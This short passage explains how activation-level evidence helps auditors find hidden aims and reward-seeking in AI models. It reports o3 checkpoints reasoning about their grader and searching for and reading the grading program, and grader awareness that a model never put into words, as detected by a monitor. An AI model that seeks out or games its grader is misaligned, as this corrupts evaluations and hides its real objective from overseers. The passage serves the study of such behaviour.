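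Evidence from inside a model can show an auditor where to look. AI agents used descriptions of activations in this way when they uncovered the trained aim of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Similar evidence exists for models that nobody deliberately trained to have a hidden aim. Højmark and colleagues report that in tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about their grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts. Some checkpoints also searched for the grading program and read it. A user who sees only the finished work would miss such reasoning and actions, which are visible in the full record.

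Other signs appear only in activations. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, an activation monitor detected awareness of a grader in around 5 percent of sampled episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. When Anthropic steered Claude Fable 5 away from its representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and it earned less reward in training, so the representation was helping to produce the rewarded behavior.
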